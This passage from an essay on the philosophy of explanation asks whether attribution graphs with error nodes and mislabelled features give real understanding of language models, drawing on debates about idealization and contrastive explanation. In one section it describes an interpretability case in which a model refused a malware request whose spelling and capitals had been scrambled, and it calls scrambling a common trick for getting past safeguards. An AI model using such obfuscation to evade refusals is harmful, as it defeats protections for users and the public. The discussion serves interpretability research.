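Elgin doesn't accept every falsehood, because she holds that a false model must be tied to the facts by exemplification. A paint sample exemplifies its colour because it has that colour and draws attention to it. The sample also has a size and a shape, but nobody expects the wall to match those. Similarly, an idealized model shares some feature with its target and makes that feature easy to see. If the language model's answer about Copenhagen depends on an early representation of the city and little else, the CLT graph exemplifies that dependence. The missing steps are then a problem only for a reader who wants to know how many steps there are.

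Rice objects that models can be useful without sharing the relevant feature with anything real. The stable pattern in the Hardy-Weinberg model occurs in no actual population. Elgin says it gives biologists a baseline from which to judge how much a factor such as migration matters. She seems right about how biologists use the model, but it is hard to see how a model can exemplify a feature its target doesn't have. The objection is to exemplification in particular, so someone could accept it and still believe that understanding can include falsehoods.

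Part of the dispute is about whether approximately true claims count as false. Elgin treats truth as all or nothing, so she counts them as strictly false. By that standard, almost every explanation with a rounded number contains a falsehood, and strict factivism looks absurd. The interesting cases for non-factivism are idealizations that are far from true.

### The ideal gas law

Doyle and colleagues work through one such case in detail, aiming to show that neither dropping nor correcting the falsehood would improve understanding, a requirement they call the Parity Condition. They treat the ideal gas law as the thing to be understood and look for the falsehood in its derivation, because the law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas and doesn't mention molecules. Other philosophers have often treated the law itself as the explanatory falsehood.

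The derivation starts from the partition function, a sum over all the states a gas could be in, each weighted by its relative probability at temperature T:

Z = Σ exp(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. Now assume that the gas consists of N identical particles that do not interact. The energy of the gas is then just the sum of the energies of its particles, so the partition function splits into a product of N factors, one per particle. A particle has twice as many states available in twice the volume, which makes each factor proportional to the volume V. The result is

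Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ / N!

where f(T) collects the terms that depend on temperature. The logarithm of Z is N ln V plus terms that don't contain V. Pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume, and the derivative of N ln V is N/V. So P = kT × N/V, or

PV = NkT

which is the ideal gas law.

The assumption that the particles do not interact is false. Doyle and colleagues add that it is inconsistent with the rest of the derivation, because a gas needs some interaction to reach equilibrium, and without equilibrium its pressure and temperature are not well defined. Yet without the assumption, the derivation stops at the first equation. They argue that the assumption makes the calculation easier, shows that interactions are irrelevant to the law, helps to explain the law and suggests models of other things. When physicists treat liquid helium-4 as a gas of non-interacting particles,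 for instance, they predict a change of phase at 3.3 kelvin. Real helium-4 becomes a superfluid at 2.17 kelvin, so the predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly implies that such a phase exists.

The claim that a falsehood can explain is the most contentious of these. "The house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the wiring wasn't faulty" sounds close to a contradiction. Doyle and colleagues suggest that the rule against such sentences may apply to everyday explanations but not to scientific ones. They add that the derivation shows how the law would differ if the energies of the gas's states were different, and many theories of explanation require this kind of dependence. Even if they are right about gases, the explanations people draw from attribution graphs look more like the one about the wiring. "The model answered 'Austin' because it had identified the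 state, but it had not identified the state" sounds just as close to a contradiction.

Quasi-factivists can reply that scientists understand the ideal gas law through the true belief that "particles do not interact" is approximately true. Doyle and colleagues answer that "it is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01, but "particles do not interact" isn't approximately true of particles that interact all the time. Ross, though on the other side of the debate, sees a similar problem with biological models that assume infinite populations, since it is unclear how any finite number could be approximately infinite. Quasi-factivists can also reply that the more accurate van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, provides better understanding. But that equation is a different law, and someone can understand the ideal gas law perfectly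 well from assumptions that don't explain the van der Waals equation.

A better reply uses the virial expansion, an equation that physicists can make as accurate as they like by adding terms:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The B term represents interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term represents interactions among three, and so on. In a thin, hot gas all of these terms are tiny, which leaves the ideal gas law. This derivation includes the interactions and shows why we can ignore them in such a gas. It seems to give a better understanding of the same law from more accurate premises, and if it does, the original assumption fails the Parity Condition.

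Doyle and colleagues give two answers. First, reaching the law by this route requires letting the volume and the number of particles grow to infinity while their ratio stays fixed, which is another idealization (they acknowledge that the philosopher John Norton denies this). Second, the virial derivation is harder. It better explains why interactions are irrelevant, but the simpler derivation shows their irrelevance more clearly. They judge the comparison mixed, or slightly in favour of the idealized version.

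Their first answer is weak if the aim is to understand how real gases behave. Real gases obey the law only approximately, and the virial expansion accounts for that without taking anything to infinity, because the extra terms are in fact small. The second answer is more persuasive, but it assumes that ease of calculation is part of understanding. A strict factivist would say that such ease only helps us reach understanding.

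The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of explanation, reads the assumption of non-interacting particles as a vivid way of making the true claim that interactions make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. Doyle and colleagues agree that scientists can be said to believe this true claim and only accept the false one for the derivation. They also allow that true belief might be the only thing of basic value in inquiry, since an idealization highlights a factor's irrelevance only if the factor really is irrelevant.

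This account of the gas relies on physicists knowing when it is safe to ignore interactions. A researcher with an attribution graph can rarely say why a given falsehood would be harmless. The argument therefore lends some support to simplifications that somebody has checked, but little to a wrong step that everybody believes.

### Explainable AI as idealized modelling

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies idealization directly to AI. He discusses an older family of methods, with LIME as his main example, that explain a complex model's decision by building a second, simpler model of it. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat", LIME generates many copies with different parts greyed out and has the classifier label each one. It then fits a linear model to those labels, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The linear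 model indicates which parts of the picture made the most difference. In one well-known case, researchers discovered with LIME that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Critics call such explanations rationalizations. The linear model computes something very different from the classifier and sometimes disagrees with it, so it may offer a plausible story about a decision that the classifier reached in some other way. Fleisher accepts both facts. He denies that they prevent understanding, because the standard model of an ideal gas also misdescribes how gases work and also gives imperfect predictions. He suggests three signs that a misrepresentation is a useful idealization rather than a mere mistake:

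- It makes the model simple enough for people to grasp.
- It flags a factor that makes no difference, typically by setting it to an obviously false value such as zero.
- It removes real influences so that one pattern stands out. Biologists who model food-sharing among vampire bats assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefits of reciprocity easier to see.

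The rationalization objection applies to attribution graphs too, since the replacement model may not work the way the original does. Fleisher's defence covers some of what makes a graph inexact. Pruning simplifies the graph and treats the removed edges as having no influence, which resembles flagging. Freezing attention is more like the assumption about bats, because it removes a real influence to make the effects of features on one another stand out. But an error node shows none of the three signs. It doesn't simplify the graph, and it represents an influence as unknown rather than negligible.

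The three signs are less useful for detecting a wrong step, which might look exactly like a good idealization until one of its predictions fails. Fleisher concedes that mistakes can also make a model simpler, and that the signs matter only in a model that succeeds in other ways, such as making accurate predictions. He also concedes that LIME and rival methods often disagree about which features mattered. He concludes that nothing rules out understanding in principle, and he would use ordinary scientific standards to judge whether a particular explanation provides any.

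*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) examines the limits of accurate prediction as evidence. It considers scientists who train a model on a natural phenomenon, explain the model, and infer how the phenomenon works. They typically check that the model's predictions match the phenomenon and that the explanation matches the model. Neither check establishes that the model works the way the phenomenon does. Suppose that a network predicts perfectly which proteins will bind to each other, and that a flawless graph traces its predictions to a pattern in the proteins' sequences. The pattern might cause the binding, or it might only tend to occur in proteins that bind for some other reason. Improving the predictions or the graph would not show which is true, because neither check uses information about the phenomenon's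 structure. Oh and Jin explicitly extend this point to circuit-level accounts, which provide more information than a list of important features, but only about the network.

Their argument therefore doesn't limit what an attribution graph can show about a language model. But similar reasoning applies if the language model is the phenomenon and the replacement model predicts it, because a close match in outputs doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Oh and Jin list several things that could fill this gap, including independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. Interventions are much easier to carry out on a language model than on most things scientists study. Without evidence of this kind, a graph is at best a candidate for what Oh and Jin call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the model might have arrived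 at its answer. A strict factivist, who treats the graph as a source of hypotheses, would largely agree.

### One graph, three verdicts

The three views disagree about a graph that predicts interventions well but has a false central step. In an invented version of the Dallas case, the graph shows "Dallas" promoting a Texas feature, which promotes "Austin". As the graph predicts, "Austin" becomes less likely when researchers suppress the Texas feature in the original model, and the model answers "Sacramento" when they activate a California feature in its place.

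But suppose that the model never identifies the state. The word "Dallas" activates representations of cities that often appear alongside it in text, such as Houston, San Antonio and Austin, and the word "capital" then selects Austin. The transcoder, which was trained to use few features, represents the whole set of cities by one feature. Researchers labelled this feature "Texas" because it is active in passages about Texas. Suppressing it suppresses all the cities, and the California feature activates Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento, so the experiments give the same results as they would if the label were right. If a reader of the graph says that the model got from Dallas to Austin by identifying the state and then retrieving its capital, she is wrong about the central step.

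A strict factivist would say she understands that the model's answer depends on "Dallas" through something researchers can suppress or replace, because this is true and they have confirmed it. The factivist would exclude her false belief that the model identified the state, however useful it was in choosing the experiments, and would conclude that she understands rather little about how the model got to "Austin". Rice would credit her with the same modal information, but would probably give the false belief a lot of weight, since it is most of her answer.

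Strict factivists would have a problem if the false claim were useful in a way that no truth could replace. For example, researchers who believe the Texas story might keep predicting the results of new interventions correctly, while colleagues who know only the confirmed facts, in neutral terms, do not. If nobody could state a further truth that explained the difference, it would be hard to maintain that understanding consists only of extracted truths.

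A quasi-factivist would also say that the reader doesn't understand how the model got to "Austin", because the false claim is central to her explanation, and no number of successful predictions makes up for that. But if she wants to know only whether the model went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" or through an intermediate step, it hardly matters whether that step represents a state or a set of cities. Her mistake is then peripheral, and the quasi-factivist would say that she does understand.

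It would count against quasi-factivism if researchers who had discovered the real mechanism still found that the Texas story gave them a better understanding of how the model reached its answer, just as Doyle and colleagues believe that physicists lose nothing by assuming non-interacting particles. It would also count against the view if people who agreed about the mechanism and the exact question still couldn't agree on whether the step was central, because quasi-factivism would then fail to settle a case that it ought to settle clearly.

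Non-factivists can credit the reader with more understanding. Elgin could say that the graph is true enough for someone who wants to control the model's answers, because it exemplifies a pattern also found in the language model, where one replaceable item stands between "Dallas" and "Austin". Doyle and colleagues could agree that the graph provides some understanding, but they would also ask whether a correction would provide more, and for someone who wants to know how the model works, it almost certainly would. They would therefore class the Texas story with Copernicus's circular orbits, as a step towards something better, rather than with the assumption of non-interacting particles.

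An ordinary experiment could raise a problem for a non-factivist who was more generous than that. Suppose researchers change the prompt to ask for the flower of the state containing Dallas. If the model identifies states, the Texas feature should promote "bluebonnet", and replacing it with the California feature should promote "poppy". If the feature only stands for a set of cities, neither should happen. Suppose neither does, and the corrected explanation predicts both this and all the earlier results and is no harder to use. Anyone who had credited the reader with understanding how the model answers questions about states would have to say that she understood this but was wrong about what it would do with the next such question. They could weaken their claim and say that she understood only how it answers questions about capitals, since her predictions about those were correct.

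## What makes a step central to an explanation

A quasi-factivist who calls the Texas step central to the explanation of "Austin" needs a reason, and there are at least four candidates. A step might be central because it supplies a large share of the influence on the output, because the output would have been different without it, because it explains why the model gave this answer rather than a particular alternative, or because every path to the answer runs through it. In easy cases all four criteria pick out the same steps, but they can also pick out very different ones, as an invented example shows.

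### Two graphs with gaps in different places

Suppose two models complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin", and researchers draw an attribution graph for each. Both graphs have a Texas feature, a "say a capital" feature that promotes capital cities in general, and a "say Austin" feature that promotes that one word. The shares of input to each node add up to 1.

In Graph A, the output receives 0.5 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.5 from an error node. We assume that the error node's unknown contribution favours all capitals equally. "Say Austin" receives 0.5 of its input from the Texas feature and 0.5 from "say a capital". The Texas feature receives all its input from the word "Dallas", and "say a capital" receives all its input from the word "capital".

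In Graph B, the output gets all its input from "say Austin", which gets 0.3 of its input from the Texas feature and 0.7 from "say a capital". The "say a capital" feature again gets all its input from the word "capital". But the Texas feature gets only 0.1 of its input from "Dallas" and the other 0.9 from an error node.

These shares give each node the following influence on "Austin":

| Node | Graph A | Graph B |
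|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Texas feature | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "say a capital" | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| the word "Dallas" | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| the word "capital" | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| error node | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The replacement score, the share that starts from words in the prompt, is 0.50 for A and 0.73 for B. B also has the better completeness score, 0.91 compared with 0.75 for A.

A reader may want to know why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". In both graphs, the Texas feature is what favours Austin. In Graph A, all of that feature's input comes from "Dallas", and the error node can't explain the preference because it pushes both words equally. Graph B has better scores, but the source of nine tenths of the Texas feature's input is unknown, so the graph leaves most of the model's preference for Austin unexplained.

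### Share of influence

Influence is the easiest of the four criteria to compute, and researchers already use it to decide which nodes to prune. It also has some experimental support. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than the feature's activation.

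That experiment measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reflects changes anywhere in the predictions. Switching off a feature that raises all capitals equally would produce a large divergence, even though Austin's lead over Sacramento stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports influence as a guide to what matters for the prediction as a whole, but what matters to a given question can differ. In Graph A, the Texas feature and "say a capital" have the same influence, but readers would not want to treat them as interchangeable.

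Shares also leave out the thresholds at which features become active. Suppose that in Graph B, "say Austin" receives 1.2 from the Texas feature and 2.8 from "say a capital". If "say Austin" needs more than 3 to become active, removing the Texas feature switches it off, and the output loses all its input. If "say Austin" needs only 2, it stays active at 70% of its former strength. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.30 in both cases.

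### Making a difference

Michael Strevens, whose reading of the ideal gas appeared earlier, holds that an explanation should include only the causes that made a difference to whether something happened, and leave out those that affected only how it happened (*Depth*, 2011, a summary of his book of the same name). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how to identify the difference-makers. The procedure starts with a full description of the causes, which entails that the event occurs. We then remove each part of the description, or make it vaguer, as long as the description still entails that the event occurs. Whatever remains is a difference-maker. For a broken window, this removes most of the physical detail, because that detail determines only the pattern of the cracks.

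The same procedure works on Graph A, given a few more invented numbers. Suppose "say Austin" adds 4 to the score for "Austin", the error node adds 4 to the score for every capital, and the highest-scoring word that isn't a capital is "the", with 3. "Austin" then scores 8 and "Sacramento" scores 4. The error node supplies half the influence on "Austin", but without it "Austin" still comes first, with 4 to 3 for "the" and 0 for "Sacramento".

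The error node did affect the model's confidence. If these three words were the only candidates, removing the node would lower the probability of "Austin" from about 98% to about 72%. So the error node is peripheral to an explanation of why the model chose "Austin" but central to an explanation of why it was nearly certain. Whether the node is central also depends on the competing words. Had "the" started with 5, removing the error node would have changed the model's answer, even though the graph for "Austin" would look the same.

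Strevens's reading of the ideal gas follows from this theory, since he holds that an idealization distorts only what made no difference to the phenomenon being explained. A quasi-factivist can borrow this idea and call a false claim peripheral when it concerns something that made no difference. This at least gives quasi-factivists a principled way to separate peripheral falsehoods from central ones, which Doyle and colleagues said they lacked.

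Applying Strevens's procedure to neural networks raises two problems. The first is that an attribution graph may not be true of the network it describes. According to a review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Strevens extracts difference-makers from a veridical causal model, meaning one that is true of its subject. Applied to an attribution graph, the procedure picks out the steps that would be central if the graph were right.

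The other problem is that the description may become too vague. "Something raised the score for 'Austin' above all the others" guarantees the answer but explains almost nothing. Strevens prevents this by requiring that the processes a description covers be similar in their fundamental physics, so a description of why a window broke can't cover both rocks and sonic booms. This requirement seems of little use inside a neural network, where identifying a state and recalling a list of Texan cities are both matrix multiplications on the same chips. Something like similarity of computation would have to replace similarity of physics, and its meaning is much less clear.

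James Woodward's interventionist account avoids the first problem because it concerns the effects of changing the system itself. Roughly, a factor helps to explain an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome, provided the change doesn't affect the outcome by some other route. Researchers can test this in a language model by suppressing the Texas features and checking whether the model still answers "Austin".

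A step can contribute to an answer even if suppressing it changes nothing, because another route may produce the same answer. Gemma-2 2B has shortcut paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the route through Texas. If each were enough by itself, suppressing only the Texas features would leave the answer unchanged, and so would suppressing only the shortcuts. A careless experimenter would conclude that neither contributed. Testing each route with the other switched off avoids this mistake. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point when they call necessity a somewhat restrictive notion, since they often find several mechanisms contributing to a result in parallel.

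### Why this answer rather than that one

Difference-making needs an outcome to make a difference to, and "the model answered 'Austin'" is less definite than it looks. It might mean Austin rather than Sacramento, or Austin rather than Houston, or a city rather than the word "the". Each of these is a contrast, and for the last step of a graph the arithmetic is simple. A word's score is the sum of the edges into it, so the gap between two words is

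score(Austin) − score(Sacramento) = Σ [edge(s→Austin) − edge(s→Sacramento)]

where the sum runs over every source s. Anything that contributes equally to both words cancels. In Graph A, "say Austin" contributes 4 − 0 and the error node contributes 4 − 4, so the whole gap of 4 comes from "say Austin". In a real graph, a researcher wouldn't have to assume that the error node treats capitals alike. The error is a known vector even though nobody can interpret it, so its direct effect on any word's score is easy to compute.

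Further back in the graph, the reader also needs to know why "say Austin" was active when a corresponding "say Sacramento" feature was not. Subtraction isn't enough to show this, because a feature below its threshold contributes nothing. Suppose both features need an input of more than 3, and that in Graph A the Texas feature and "say a capital" each supply 2 to "say Austin". "Say a capital" would also supply 2 to "say Sacramento", but without a California feature to add to it, "say Sacramento" stays off. The Texas feature is therefore the step that separates the two cities.

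A different contrast moves the central gap from Graph B to Graph A. Suppose the question is why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Houston", and that the Texas feature promotes both cities equally. The relevant difference is then that Austin is a capital. Graph B traces this completely to the word "capital", and its large gap concerns something the two cities share. In Graph A, the unknown contribution favours capitals, so it supplies half of Austin's lead over Houston.

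Ameisen and colleagues give a real case with the same structure. Their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% confidence, and the graph has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through basketball features that promote "basketball" and count against "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features changed the score for "basketball" a lot but changed the other group of features much less. Both paths therefore affected the output. But going by the graph, only the Jordan path explains why the model chose basketball over football, so a mistake about the sport path would not change that explanation.

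The contrast being explained mostly determines what is central, and checking whether a step makes a difference to that contrast shows whether the step meets the standard. A claim about a step is central if the step makes a difference to the contrast and the contrast would be left unexplained if the claim were false. Influence is a good way to find candidate steps but a poor way to judge whether they are central.

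### Steps with no way round them

The remaining criterion is position, which can make a step look more central than it is. In Graph B, every path to the output passes through "say Austin", but that step shows only that the model was about to write "Austin". An explanation that got this step right and the Texas step wrong would be nearly useless.

The criterion that a central step must be on every path works better if it considers only paths from the words that distinguish the prompt from the one it is contrasted with. The word "Dallas" separates this prompt from one about Los Angeles, and in both graphs every path from "Dallas" runs through the Texas feature. But a step can be central even if some paths avoid it. The route through Texas is still important in Gemma-2 2B, although some shortcuts go around it. In the acronym case, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have their own path to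 "DAG", so none of the three is on every path, but an explanation of the letters needs all of them.

A step's position also depends on the transcoder. In the Copenhagen example, a claim about the fifth link in the chain is hard to avoid when explaining the per-layer graph, but it has no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. It would be odd if the choice of transcoder changed what a reader needed to know about the model.

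A step's position indicates how much damage a gap there will do. Ameisen and colleagues warn of "chain-breaking", in which a transcoder lacks one feature in a chain of unavoidable steps and researchers can't trace anything that came before it. A missing feature on one of several parallel paths does much less damage. This is a reason to check unavoidable steps most carefully, without assuming that they are central.

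### Whether the steps come apart

All four criteria assume that one can consider the steps of a graph separately. Philosophers often make the same assumption about idealizations. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the standard view is that a falsehood in a scientific model is harmless if it distorts only features irrelevant to what the model explains, and that one can usually show this for one falsehood at a time. Rice rejects this view in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, arguing that the assumptions in an idealized model interact and misrepresent most features of its target, so there is no accurate part to separate from the inaccurate part. If his argument also holds for attribution graphs, it is a mistake to sort their claims into central and peripheral.

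Graphs are in a better position than most of Rice's examples because the input to each feature is a plain sum, so correcting one edge leaves the others unchanged. The features are less independent, since a transcoder learns all of them together under a penalty on how many are active. Ameisen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature covers some of the cases a general one would otherwise cover, leaving a hole in the general feature. The result might be a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A label of "U.S. cities" would then be wrong because of what two other features do, and a prompt about New York could expose the mistake where a prompt about Dallas would not. Sorting is still possible, but anyone who finds a false label in a peripheral place should check whether a central feature has the matching hole.

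### "Boring" but necessary parts

Researchers judge which steps are central whenever they turn a graph into a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, left "boring" but necessary parts out of their simplified diagrams, and for that reason chose not to measure whether the highlighted parts are sufficient for the model's behaviour.

The contrast criterion is a good reason to leave such parts out. Features for "this is a math problem" presumably help every numerical answer about equally, so they can't explain why the model wrote 95 rather than 94. But they may be the whole explanation of why it wrote a number at all. Strevens also allows scientists to treat part of a system as a black box, taking what it does for granted while they explain something else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, they put that part into a "framework", and explaining how it works would in principle make the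 explanation deeper.

If researchers don't measure sufficiency, a reader can't tell whether they left out a part because it was boring or because they couldn't make sense of it. A poor sufficiency score would be ambiguous, as Ameisen and colleagues recognize, but without a score the reader has to rely on the researchers' taste.

They suggest that future work take the more principled approach of considering a family of prompts and disregarding the features present in all of them. In the family "The state containing … has its capital in", with a different city each time, "say a capital" would be active throughout and so would be disregarded, while the Texas and California features would remain. This amounts to testing many contrasts at once. The result still depends on which prompts are chosen, since a family that also asked for each state's largest city would bring "say a capital" back. A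 feature could also be present in every prompt and still matter because it is stronger in some than in others.

Researchers could also measure sufficiency for a single contrast. They would replace the highlighted Texas features with California ones, leave all other features as they are, and count how often the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A high count would show that the highlighted features are enough to determine which of the two answers the model gives, given everything else it is doing, which researchers would not have to list.

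### Who decides what is central

If what is central depends on the question being asked, it also depends on what the person asking wants to know. Several philosophers of interpretability accept something close to this. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count an element as relevant only in relation to someone's aims in studying the system. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and hold that the most important level of mechanism depends largely on researchers' practical goals.

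Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the fullest statement in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call explanations value-laden, meaning that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who wants to make crude interventions on a model can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. In Graph A, for example, the error node is a serious defect if the measure is the whole set of predicted probabilities, but not if the measure is the difference in score between "Austin" and "Sacramento".

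If interests decide what is central to an explanation, it is hard to see what would stop a researcher from calling every mistake peripheral. Doyle and colleagues made this complaint against quasi-factivism. Suppose a researcher publishes the explanation that the model identified Texas and then retrieved its capital, and the "Texas" feature later turns out to stand for a set of Texan cities. The researcher can reply that they claimed only that some intermediate step came between "Dallas" and "Austin", and that what the step represented was a peripheral detail.

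Whether an error is central can depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts a case in which two groups analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid. At least one group is wrong about something central if the question is which mechanism the model uses, but both could call the disagreement peripheral if the question is only what the model will output.

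The best reply is that interests affect which question is asked, but not what the right answer is. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) attributes a position like this to Woodward, on which context fixes the contrast but doesn't otherwise affect how good the explanation is. Someone has to decide whether to ask about Sacramento or Houston. Once they have, it is a fact about Graph B that most of the input to the step that matters is unknown, even if they would like that to be peripheral. Kvanvig's answer to Riggs is similar, since Riggs can choose what he claims to understand about his wife, but not which mistakes would undermine the claim.

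Ayonrinde and Jaburi also reject relativism about the answer. They require mechanistic explanations to give a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. This requirement is reasonable for the chain that answers a particular question, though it would rule out nearly every attribution graph if it covered everything that affects an output. It also gives the expected result for the Sacramento question, because the chain from "Dallas" to "Austin" is continuous in Graph A but breaks at the Texas feature in Graph B.

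But the reply has force only if the researcher chooses the question before seeing where the gaps are. The researcher with the Texas explanation could have written down in advance that the question was why "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", that the measure was the difference between the two answers' scores, and that the explanation would fail if the crucial feature didn't represent the state. The later retreat would then clearly be a change of subject.

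A criterion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch might seem to make this precaution unnecessary. They prefer explanations that are hard to vary, and define such an explanation as one at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is. Adding a special exception for each failed prediction improves the fit but raises the complexity, so an exception is justified only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity. This discourages patches, but it compares explanations of the same data, and a researcher who quietly replaces the question with an easier one has changed what counts as data. A retreat to "some intermediate step" may even score well, since it is simpler than the original claim.

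Fixing the question first is difficult during exploration. Ameisen and colleagues value their method partly because it allows exploration without a hypothesis, and someone exploring a graph often doesn't know which contrast is interesting until they find it. Researchers could solve this with the usual remedy from other sciences, finding the question on one set of prompts and testing the answer on another. Stating a question in advance also doesn't make it a good one. A researcher who expects trouble with the Texas feature can choose to ask about Houston, but readers will at least see that this was the question and that the explanation doesn't account for Sacramento.

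The contrast also has to be specific enough. The question "Why 'Austin' rather than 'Sacramento'?" doesn't determine whether the Texas feature must represent the state, because a feature representing a set of Texan cities would also favour Austin over Sacramento. A reader who cares about the difference has to ask whether the model reached "Austin" by identifying the state rather than by recalling cities that often appear alongside Dallas. The label on the Texas feature is central to that question, but it wouldn't be central to one that only contrasted output words.

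## When reconstruction error hides the central step

A quasi-factivist can tolerate an error node if what it hides is peripheral to the question, but the graph can't show whether the hidden part is peripheral. In some published cases the hidden part doesn't seem to have mattered, but in at least one it included nearly everything relevant to the question.

### The case for harmless error

Ameisen and colleagues report that they identified interesting mechanisms in their examples despite the error nodes. When they suppressed or strengthened the features involved, they typically saw the effects they expected on the output and on other features.

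This is a good reason to think that error is often harmless. But an intervention on a traced path shows only that this path matters, and an untraced path might matter too. The examples are also the ones that worked. Shi and colleagues note that, in the companion paper of case studies, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes may not have caused the other failures, since frozen attention can also ruin a graph. Still, we can't learn how often error is harmless from successes alone.

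### A refusal nobody could trace

Ameisen and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. Someone obfuscated a request to write malicious software by scrambling the request's spelling and capitals, and a model refused it. Refusal features were active on the opening tokens of the assistant's turn. On the request's tokens, almost all the graph's nodes were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input.

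There are at least three plausible explanations of the refusal. The model may have decoded the request in the scrambled text and recognized it as harmful. It may have responded to a few suspicious words that were still readable. Or it may have reacted to the scrambling itself, which is a common trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Anyone who asks why the model refused wants to know which of these happened, but the graph is compatible with all of them. It correctly shows that refusal features led to a refusal, but that does almost nothing to answer the question.

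The error is therefore central, even though nothing in the graph is false. Researchers could narrow down the explanations without a graph by scrambling a harmless request in the same way. If the model refused that too, it would suggest that the scrambling causes the refusal. But circuit tracing was supposed to improve on this kind of input-output testing.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find the failure surprising, because the prompt is unusual and the transcoder probably handles it poorly. That explanation is fair but uncomfortable, because transcoders are likely to fit worst on strange prompts, such as attempts to trick the model, and people particularly want explanations for those.

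This failure is at least obvious, because a graph made almost entirely of error nodes clearly doesn't explain the refusal. A graph like Graph B, which scores well but has a gap at the central step, could mislead people more easily. How likely that is depends partly on what the errors contain.

### What the errors contain

Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs a vector inside the model from a few active features, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. The part an autoencoder fails to reconstruct could include features it hasn't learned, inaccuracy it introduces itself, or dense structure, meaning information present on so many tokens that a sparse code represents it badly.

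Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these by asking how well a linear map can predict the error from the original vector. The reasoning is easiest to see with two features. Suppose that

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and f₁ and f₂ are the features' strengths. If the autoencoder has learned only d₁, its error is f₂d₂. The dot product of d₂ with x is f₂, so the error equals d₂(d₂·x), which is a linear function of x. A missing feature thus leaves an error that a linear map can predict. Inaccuracy from the autoencoder's own thresholds generally doesn't, because a threshold is nonlinear.

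Engels and colleagues used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitting such maps on 150,000 vectors and testing them on another 97,000. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. (Shi and colleagues point out that this figure is an average over coordinates, so it isn't exactly a share of the total error.) Predicting the size of the error was easier, at 70% to 95%.

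Some of the linearly predictable error might come from shrinkage rather than missing features. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original vectors, and an error that was just a small copy of the original vector x would be perfectly predictable from x. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity with x near 1. The actual similarity was around 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of the predictable error.

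The unpredictable remainder looks somewhat different from the predictable part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each, the one trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These modest differences fit the idea that the remainder contains fewer missing features, but they don't show that it contains none. The remainder also affects the model's predictions, since both parts of the error damaged them roughly in proportion to their size.

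Larger autoencoders learn more features and leave less error, though the improvement slows down. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features available. With 16,384 features, the formula gives 31%. With 64 times as many, it gives 22%. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the autoencoders anyone measured, so it may not be a real limit, but it suggests that size alone won't remove the error soon.

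There is also evidence that dense structure is meaningful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoder features that are active on many tokens, which some researchers had suspected were training artefacts. Removing the directions these features occupy and retraining the autoencoders suppressed new dense features, so the density seems to come from the model itself. Some of the features tracked position or parts of speech, and others signalled particular letters in the output.

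Sun and colleagues examined what autoencoders had learned but did not study what they had left out. A penalty on active features discourages an autoencoder from representing dense information, so a sparse copy might well leave some of that information in the error. This could matter a great deal for some questions. For example, a signal for the next letter would be central to explaining how a model wrote "DAG".

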